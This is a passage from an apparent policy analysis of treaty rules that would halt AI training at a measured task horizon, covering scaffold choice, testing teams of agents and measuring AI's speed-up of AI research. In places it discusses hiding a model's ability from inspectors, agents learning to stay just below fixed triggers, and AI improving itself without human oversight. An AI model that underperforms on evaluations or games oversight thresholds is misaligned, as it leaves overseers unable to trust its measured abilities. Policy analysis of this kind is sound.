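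This rule leaves the developer to decide which scaffold is its best. A company advertising a model has an incentive to choose the scaffold with the highest score, but a company facing a halt could give inspectors last year's scaffold and keep a better one for its own researchers. Inspectors would depend heavily on what the company told them. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and about what the model could do and access, even though no halt depended on the result.

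A rule could test each model in a published set of scaffolds and count its best result, so a model that performed poorly in one could still do better in another. To hide its model's ability, a developer would have to make the model perform badly in all of them or keep a better scaffold secret. Gundlach and colleagues recommend taking the best result from several scaffolds to find an AI's maximum ability, and using the scaffold people will actually deploy to predict ordinary performance. Results under the rule could be compared as measures of the most each model could do with public methods. The set would still need updating as programmers published better scaffolds.

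Testing a model in several scaffolds is expensive, since one METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. Taking the highest result also tends to overstate the horizon, because the measurements are noisy. If five scaffolds are equally good and chance typically moves a measured horizon by 20%, the highest of the five results will be about 24% above the true horizon on average. METR avoids most of this by using its practice tasks to choose one scaffold before the main test.

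### METR's comparison of February 2026

Many programmers expected Claude Code and Codex to beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned them for their own models. A METR researcher tested this in February 2026. METR already had horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The researcher added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, after changing both tools slightly to show the agents how many tokens they had left and to retry requests that timed out. The researcher then read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial tools did much worse. In some of them, the scoring software had rejected correct answers over a stray space or line break, so the researcher rescored them.

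METR compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both horizons for each sample. Two equally good scaffolds should each have the longer horizon in about half the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had also shown no major improvement.

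Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds. A graph of score against tokens suggested that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code might still have been improving near the limit, so the researcher reran it with four times as many tokens. The preliminary horizon was almost the same.

METR's adapted versions of the two tools were still rough, and the researcher thought small improvements, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done better in that tool than plain GPT-5, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. Some transcripts showed a poor fit between the tools and the test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report to a user who did not exist, offering to save its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that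 its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Programmers mostly use these tools interactively and would have intervened.

The bootstrap percentages show how often one scaffold beat the other but not by how much, and METR's measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both scaffolds alike, so the comparison is more precise than the interval suggests, but it still can't rule out a modest advantage for either scaffold.

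According to a footnote to the comparison, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe in preliminary measurements, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This makes it difficult to choose a single reference scaffold, because either choice would have put one developer closer to a halt than the other.

### Evidence that the scaffold matters more

Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different conclusion using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on public tests. The results covered 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tests of software, web browsing, scientific work and other areas. On most tests, each model ran in both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for that test.

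They first predicted the scores from the test and the price of the run, which together accounted for about half the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate that saving with roughly two years of the usual fall in the price of running AI.

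A scaffold that works well for one model could also work badly for another. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved to a different scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in the specialised scaffold tended not to do best in Claude Code. On SciCode, by contrast, the ranking stayed largely the same across scaffolds.

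Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models of similar ability. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source programs. The simplest scaffold could not retry failed steps or compress old text. The fullest could do both, check the model's work and return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. Scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did.

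The choice of models explains part of that ratio. Zhang and colleagues picked three with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, so the model could not make much difference. Their experiment shows that a ranking of similar models is unreliable unless they are all tested in the same scaffold. It doesn't show that a scaffold can make up for a much weaker model, and they exclude that case from their argument.

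*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), also concludes that the scaffold is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete. But it lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold as an open measurement problem.

### Why the findings differ

The size of the effect depends heavily on how good the worse scaffold is. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of a small set of software tasks with that scaffold and 68% with SWE-Agent, which is designed for such work. METR's ReAct scaffold is simple, but it doesn't seem to hinder the model.

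Tests that compare two competent scaffolds usually find small differences. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study that ran five models on nearly 500 programming tasks. Success rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, were equivalent to within five points, though a third scaffold did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered which ones an agent solved about as often as rerunning the same agent did. In *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), which covered 12 models and 53,100 runs, five scaffolds averaged between 42.9% and 45.2% on everyday office tasks. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that in investment banking the scaffold had only a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time.

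Stronger models also seem to depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that SWE-bench Verified scores in different scaffolds ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In February 2025, Apollo Research forecast that by January 2026 agents in basic scaffolds would solve 54% of these tasks and the best agents 87%. The gap turned out smaller, mostly because agents in basic scaffolds did better than forecast. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a basic scaffold, and according to the survey, companies' own scaffolds were only 2 to 4 points ahead of the best open-source ones.

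More recent results support the same conclusion. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) discusses tests in which the company Ramp ran models both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one. GPT-6.1 Terra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna each lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. General ability can't fully explain these differences, because Muse Wonder, which is about as capable as GPT-6.1 Terra on a broad index, lost only 0.8.

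*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. No scaffold completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. Three richer scaffolds usually made little difference to strong models, but the completion rate of one weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was 29 percentage points lower in Codex. Because every request began a new conversation, the experiment provides little evidence about how well scaffolds manage a long memory.

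Differences in budget explain much of the remaining disagreement. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared two models in three scaffolds and found gaps of 0 to 8 points in success, but up to 40-fold differences in tokens spent per solved task. Gundlach and colleagues asked how well an agent performs for its price, so a wasteful scaffold counted against it. METR gave its agents enough tokens that waste hardly mattered. If a treaty test had a tight token budget, differences in efficiency would affect the measured horizon.

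A small context window has a similar effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which an agent with a small context window had to fix 169 faults. Changing only how the scaffold managed the text in that window raised the number fixed from 43 to 72, and the improvement carried over to three other models. This result is probably the most relevant to month-long tasks, which can fill even a large context window many times over.

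Average scores can hide larger effects on particular kinds of task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks and found almost no overall difference between Anthropic's scaffold and a neutral one. With Anthropic's scaffold, the model scored 9 points lower on work in existing programs and 23.7 points higher on contest problems, although Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results. Huxiu reports a larger recent difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the test's standard scaffold and 98.6% in another, at about a third less cost. Even a leading model can therefore do far worse in a reference scaffold than in a better one.

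### How large an allowance the evidence supports

An allowance for scaffolds would be a safety margin of the kind METR proposed in 2024. Its size should be a multiple of the horizon, whereas most of the experiments report percentages of tasks solved. METR's logistic curve gives a rough conversion. If a better scaffold raises the success rate from p₁ to p₂ on tasks of similar length, the horizon changes by the factor

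h₂/h₁ = [(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ / (1 − p₁))]^(1/β)

where β is the slope, about 0.86 in METR's early data. Zhang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The odds of success rise from 0.85 to 1.24, and the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.6.

| Comparison | Success rate | Implied change in horizon | Effect on the date of a halt |
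|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of five scaffolds, average of 12 models (Ewington-Pitsos) | 42.9% to 45.2% | 1.1 times | about half a month |
| Opus 4.5, SEAL to Claude Code (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.9% to 55.4% | 1.6 times | 2.3 months |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, generic scaffold to its maker's (micjm) | 60.6% to 70.4% | 1.7 times | 2.6 months |
| GLM-5.1, simplest scaffold to fullest (Zhang and colleagues) | 52.5% to 65.5% | 1.9 times | 3.3 months |
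| Better text management in a small context window (*Identical Runs, Different Results*) | 25.4% to 42.6% | 2.5 times | 4.7 months |
| Sonnet 4.5, general-purpose scaffold to SWE-Agent (Zhang and colleagues) | 34% to 68% | 5.2 times | 8.6 months |

The dates assume that horizons double every 3.6 months. The factors are probably somewhat low because these tests mix tasks of different lengths, so a given gain in the average score requires a larger change in horizon.

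For a strong model with ample tokens, in a scaffold that inspectors have chosen on practice tasks, an allowance of about 1.5 looks reasonable. With a cutoff of 167 hours, the halt would begin at a measured 111 hours, about two months earlier than with no allowance. A more cautious allowance of 2 would cover all but the last two rows of the table. ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is still larger than that allowance.

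An allowance large enough to cover the last row would be impractical. Dividing 167 hours by 5.2 gives 32 hours, barely above the 27 hours that METR has already measured. Inspectors can guard against such cases much more easily by trying several scaffolds, including the developer's own, before the main test. The published set is therefore the best of the three rules, provided inspectors can also examine the scaffolds a developer uses internally.

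The allowance is least certain for the tasks that matter most to a treaty. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that take a person minutes or hours, and a scaffold's handling of memory may matter much more in tasks that take a month. None of these comparisons included a scaffold that coordinated dozens of agents, so a factor of 1.5 or 2 does not account for large teams.

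## The case for measuring teams of agents

An allowance of 1.5 or 2 covers the gain from a better scaffold for one agent, but the forty-agent team in the earlier example reached about 400 hours against 27 for its best member, a factor of almost 15. To account for that factor, a treaty with a 167-hour cutoff would have to either test the team itself or start the halt when a single agent measures 11 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above that, at about 12 hours, in March 2026.

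### The argument from consequences

A halt is meant to prevent certain events, and whether they happen depends on what work gets finished, not on how many agents shared it. The cutoff of month-long programming jobs is a proxy for some ability that the parties fear. Kaplan, for example, wants to avoid AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

A team may have the dangerous ability even if each of its agents, tested alone, falls below the cutoff. If so, a rule based on testing one agent at a time would let training continue after the team had gained that ability.

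Most of the dispute is about whether teams can do much more than their members. The case for measuring teams doesn't depend on most teams doing so, because one that does could be enough to cause the harm. But if teams hardly ever outperformed their best member on long tasks, a team test would add expense and legal disputes without changing the date of a halt.

Incentives make the problem worse. Under a single-agent rule, a developer whose best agent was approaching the cutoff would have a reason to move staff from training longer-horizon agents to writing better planners. Its AI could then keep getting more done while its official result stayed at, say, 150 hours.

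### Who argues that ability can come from groups

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become generally intelligent without anyone building a generally intelligent agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each good at a limited range of tasks, with further services to coordinate them and develop new ones. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so AI would gradually automate those too. The collection as a whole could then improve AI technology without any single agent rewriting its own code.

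Drexler's main evidence was human organisations, which already do things far beyond any individual. Running a chemical plant takes organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. People learn these separately, and there would be little benefit in merging the daily work. He also cited a translation system in which a managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks had specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. That example shows division of labour inside one trained model, so it is only indirect evidence about teams of agents.

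*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Its author had come away from the report picturing a separate model trained from scratch for every job in the economy. Drexler's later summary, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, nevertheless keeps his central claim and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The criticism matters for a treaty because a team of forty copies of one general model has no specialists in Drexler's sense. Any advantage would have to come from splitting the work, checking it, and giving each copy less to keep track of.

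*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states the worry most directly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill or tools, and split up tasks that none could manage. The group could get around the limits of one agent's context window or training data. AI agents can also exchange information faster than human staff, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers.

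Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to analyse trends with code. The coordinator then writes the summary. A single agent with all those tools could probably write the same report, so the example is better evidence that agents can pool tools than that they can complete longer tasks. The hypothesis is about breadth of skill, whereas a horizon cutoff is about task length. The two are related because a month-long project usually includes several kinds of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work, so one weak area could stop a single agent from finishing a project even if it was strong in everything else.

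They think an ordinary network of agents could suddenly become a patchwork AGI if someone introduced a coordinator that was better at dividing and assigning work. This would be especially difficult for a rule based on individual agents, because no model would have changed and retesting each agent separately would not reveal the difference. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of AI agents, discusses the hypothesis and describes the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

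Tomašev and colleagues offer a hypothesis to prepare for, and say their framework concerns a future network of agents, not the present one. They also note, against the argument from consequences, that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and restrict messages between agents but can't easily read one model's internal reasoning. Drexler likewise considered systems of services safer than a single self-improving agent. Two AI setups with the same horizon might therefore not be equally dangerous.

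How much this weakens the case depends on the danger. If the danger is one AI quietly pursuing its own plan for months, a team whose messages people can inspect may well be safer. But with very rapid AI research, or a weapon somebody wants built, the finished work causes the harm, and inspecting the messages helps only if somebody then stops the work. A developer's private team also might not have the controls that Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

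### The nearest existing proposals

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to halt training when a team of agents reaches a given time horizon. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes testing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement lists limits on training compute, including a ban on post-training above 10²³ operations. The agreement would also cover computing clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s, a common AI chip. This would include the machines that run large teams, but the definition is based on computing capacity rather than on what a team can accomplish.

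*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit so that a skilled, well-funded group would need at least an agreed period to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. This threshold also involves a team and is measured in time, but the team is the group developing the dangerous AI, and the time is how much warning the world would have rather than the length of a task.

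Tomašev and colleagues come closest. They suggest treating a network of agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that the most capable groups could complete. Warning signs, such as a sudden jump in benchmark scores or one agent creating new agents very quickly, would set off automatic restrictions. These range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential agent activity.

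Three changes would turn this into a task-horizon trigger. The parties would need a cutoff in hours, which the paper doesn't give. They would have to stop training, whereas the paper's measures stop running agents. They would also have to publish the cutoff, while Tomašev and colleagues want some trigger conditions kept hidden and changing, because advanced agents would learn to stay just below fixed ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, in which case overseers should watch the rate of growth as well as any threshold.

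### Where a team ends

A treaty that tests teams has to define what counts as a team. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for harm by AI agents, points out that what people call a single agent is often several running copies of more than one model, and that AIs can copy, split and merge at will. Any limit inspectors set on the number of agents in a tested team would therefore be arbitrary.

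Spending makes this worse. If a hundred agents do better than forty, and a thousand better still, the horizon partly measures the tester's bank balance. The obvious remedy is to fix the budget, so that the quantity under test is

H(B) = the longest horizon of any permitted team that spends at most B on each task.

The trigger then doesn't need to specify the number of agents, because a developer can spend B on a few expensive agents or many cheap ones. How much the choice of B matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. If, for illustration, the horizon grew in proportion to B^0.3, a tenfold larger budget would double the horizon and bring the halt forward by 3.6 months at the November 2026 growth rate. If the horizon levelled off beyond a certain budget, any B above that point would give the same date.

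Drafters would also have to choose whether to limit a team's budget in dollars or in computing operations. As prices fell, the same dollar budget would pay for a larger team every year, so the measured horizon could rise without a new model. A limit on operations would avoid that, but it would ignore that a real laboratory could also afford more computing as prices fell. If the parties fear automated research, the dollar limit is probably closer to what they want to know, and they should set it near what a laboratory would pay for an important project.

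A second difficulty is that a team may combine models from several companies. One company's model might plan and another's might write code, in a team assembled by a third company. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner. They draw on corporate law to assign responsibility, since it can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. A treaty that followed this approach would hold the company that assembled and ran the team responsible for the result.

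One could instead remove each model in turn and see whether the horizon drops below the cutoff, but this test can make every company responsible, or none. Suppose a team reaches 180 hours against a 167-hour cutoff. If its horizon falls to 150 hours without the planning model and to 60 without the coding model, both models were necessary for the crossing. If each model could do the other's job equally well, removing either one would leave the team at 180 hours, and neither company would seem responsible. Under a treaty in which one crossing halts frontier training everywhere, the halt can begin before this is settled. Attribution is needed mainly to decide who had a duty to report the result, or who should pay a penalty for hiding it.

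Ordinary programs are easier to handle, because a team test could follow METR in giving people and agents the same tools. Agents could use a compiler or a search engine if the person whose time set the task's length had one too.

Teams are harder to define when they include people. A software company whose engineers use AI tools includes agents and finishes projects that would take one person many years, so a careless definition of a team would put thousands of businesses over the cutoff as soon as the treaty took effect. Banning human help during the test solves this, because the result then depends on what the AI can do by itself. The ban would have to start before the test, since an engineer who knew the task could otherwise write a detailed plan for it into the planner's instructions. Inspectors could require the developer to hand over the team's software before any of its staff had seen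 the tasks.

This rule excludes some teams that matter. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human participation could make the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, but they would still count a group, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and used people only for narrow specialist jobs or physical tasks. A team that needed two hours of an engineer's advice on a 400-hour project would fail a test that barred human help, even though hiring the engineer would be easy. Allowing a little help would also be a problem, because the engineer might settle the hardest design decisions in those two hours. A lower cutoff for unaided teams seems more workable than a limit on advice.

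Other drafters have also faced a definition that covers too much. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing that AI companies use to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They chose a narrower one, partly so that companies could still use computing for safety work, but they would rather wrongly include an activity than wrongly leave it out. They also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. A similar minimum size would let a team rule ignore the online shop with its five agents.

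### Speed, volume and length

Adding agents can produce three different improvements, and only one of them lengthens the time horizon.

First, a team can work faster than a single agent. Suppose one agent can repair a shop's payment system in four hours, a task that would take a programmer 20. Five agents might divide the search for the fault and finish in one hour, but the single agent could already do the task.

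Volume means completing more separate tasks. If forty agents each repair a different shop's payment system, and each repair would take a person 20 hours, together they do 800 hours' worth of human work. METR would count this as a 20-hour task done forty times.

A team has a longer task horizon than its members when it completes a connected job that none of them could complete alone. If a single agent loses track partway through writing a 400-hour program and the team delivers one that works, the team has a longer horizon on that type of job.

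A time limit can make a team seem able to do longer tasks than a single agent when it is only faster. If every task has a 24-hour limit, an agent that would need 60 hours fails, while a team that splits the work may finish in ten. Inspectors should therefore give the single agent enough time to finish and the same total token budget as the team. If forty agents have 8 million tokens each, the single agent should get 320 million, because with only 8 million it might fail by running out.

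Repeated attempts are a borderline case. A team could try one job forty times and let a checker choose the best result. This adds no coordination between the agents, but it can raise the chance of finishing a long job, so judged by its consequences it should count. The method works only if the checker can recognise a good result without human help.

Research on agents sometimes uses definitions of a long task that mix volume and length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task by the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight, for example. They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into one task, such as extra permission checks on a computer. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks, and its length is

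H* = H₁* + H₂* + … + H_k* + ε

where each H_i* is the number of actions in one task and ε is the extra work of switching between them and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. By this measure, a thousand separate mathematics problems do make a very long task.

That is reasonable when one agent must keep track of everything, but it would be misleading in a comparison with a team, whose agents can each take one problem without remembering the rest. A test set full of such tasks would make teams look much better than single agents, while giving the parties little evidence about whether teams can handle a project whose parts depend on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable definition, under which a task is long if its outcome depends on keeping information, managing dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions.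 Wang, Wen and colleagues also warn against judging length by the number of operations an agent performs, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

### Timing work that people do in groups

METR prefers tasks that are hard to split, and it times individuals. Neither practice suits month-long projects very well, because people commonly share such work. A task set that excluded everything a group could divide would leave out much of what companies and laboratories do.

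A program might need 40 hours of design, seven parts that take 40 hours each, and 80 hours to join the parts and repair the faults. One programmer would need 400 hours. Seven programmers could build the parts at the same time, but the design would still have to come first and the joining and repairs last. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is 40 + 40 + 80 = 160 hours, and adding people who work at the same pace could not shorten it. If the seven also spent a total of 120 hours on meetings and misunderstandings, the project would use 520 hours of labour.

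| Way of counting | Length of this program | Result with a 167-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One person's working time | 400 hours | above |
| Total labour of a group, including coordination | 520 hours | above |
| Longest chain of dependent steps | 160 hours | below |

Counting total labour would make a task look longer if the human group doing it were badly managed. Counting only the longest chain of dependent steps handles repetitive work best, because a thousand separate one-hour problems would count as one hour. But experts would have to agree on the best way to divide each project, and a better division found later could shorten the chain. The time one person would need is closest to METR's existing measure and allows a direct comparison between a team and a single agent.

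That option still needs a rule to exclude jobs that are long only because they contain many short tasks. Inspectors could ask whether people given separate pieces at the start could finish the job by handing in their results, without ever talking to one another. If so, the job is a collection of shorter tasks. The 400-hour program would not be such a collection, because somebody has to design it first and make the parts work together. The agents would receive the whole job and have to divide it themselves, so the test would also measure how well they divide it.

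Finding one person to time is also a problem, because a project may need a database specialist, a security expert and a designer, and few people are all three. Suppose a lone programmer needs 400 hours, including 100 to learn about security, while specialists would need 300 in total. Using the programmer's time would credit the AI with 100 hours for knowledge it already had from training. As a check, drafters could time small groups of specialists and add up only the hours each spent on the work itself.

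Even a sound measurement of a team's horizon would leave out speed and volume. A laboratory might run ten thousand agents on separate experiments that would each take a researcher 16 hours, or two working days. That is 160,000 hours of human work, about what eighty people do in a year, and the agents might finish it in an afternoon. If the experiments were worth running, they could speed up AI research a great deal, even though none would take a person more than two days and the team's horizon might be far below the cutoff.

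## The case for measuring AI's effect on AI research instead

Parties who mainly fear runaway AI research could measure the research directly. Someone with access to the records of the laboratory with ten thousand agents could estimate how much its models' improvement had sped up. A halt would begin once AI had, say, doubled a company's rate of progress. The parties would not have to choose between testing a model, an agent and a team, because the result would reflect everything the company runs and the people who run it.

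The quantity to measure is a ratio,

A = r / r₀

where r is the rate at which a company's models are improving and r₀ is the rate at which they would improve if its staff had no help from AI. Evaluators can estimate r from test scores. They can't observe r₀, so they usually start from the company's rate in an earlier period and try to allow for other changes since then, such as hiring.

### Amodei's speed limit

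Supporters of this approach worry most about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering training data, as it has for years. At the other is what he calls "full RSI", in which each model builds the next "without any human intervention and understanding".

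*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement (RSI) among five principles for American legislation. A waiting period would begin when a developer has a new model with "significantly greater capabilities", and until it ended the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (passage reproduced in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

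A waiting period restricts what a developer does with a model, so it applies equally to one copy and ten thousand. But somebody still has to decide which models are significantly more capable, and the test for that needs a scaffold, a budget and a limit on copies. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

Kaplan says he wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and he would track both pretraining loss and AI's effect on research. An outside attempt to measure that effect used Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as the main public evidence.

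### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, and together worked the hours of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

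For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. It found that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

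Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause of the speed-up.

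These estimates imply that A is less than 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without it, so A is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 gives an A of 1.2, and an overall acceleration of 3 gives an A of 2.1. A treaty with a threshold of 2 would therefore have to specify whether it meant the whole acceleration or only AI's part. METR's central estimate reaches the threshold if the treaty counts the whole acceleration, but not if it counts only AI's part.

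Faster progress is also different from full RSI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check, midway through the assessment, of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

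### OpenAI's research tasks

In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that results depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models.

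On METR's logistic curve, with its early slope of 0.86, 46% success on tasks of around three hours would imply a horizon of about two and a half hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured on its own tasks. The comparison is rough because the jobs are different and OpenAI's researchers choose which ones to give to agents. If they give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

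Completing a task may also contribute little to developing the next model. In an earlier September post with the same main title, OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Estimating progress without AI

The approach's main weakness is that r₀ is a guess. Companies could ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers vary widely and don't match the measured rate of progress.

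| What was measured | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 (Anthropic) | 8 times |
| Anthropic research staff's estimate of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed with its best internal model, October 2026 (Brinsa) | 12 times |
| Rate of capability progress at Anthropic, October 2026 (METR) | about 2 times |

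Anthropic warns that the first two figures probably overstate the gain. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff replied with emoji. Even if it were accurate, research as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose AI makes half of a 100-hour project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, which consists of waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. The project then takes about 54 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

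Researchers have tried to make such estimates more exact. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one way to define a fourfold gain, which is that AI is as useful as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Its author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. Kwa (2026) inferred from the eightfold increase in code that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

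To measure AI's effect on AI research, one would normally run an experiment in which some developers work with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the study will underestimate the effect. METR also found that time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

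*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several measures together because none is adequate alone. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing, and what share of its research budget goes to capital instead of people. These records would make a large change harder to hide, but they still wouldn't give a value for r₀. A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting total acceleration, whatever its cause. A company that sped up only by hiring well might then trigger a halt, which the parties could accept if they feared fast progress itself.

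### Detecting the effect late

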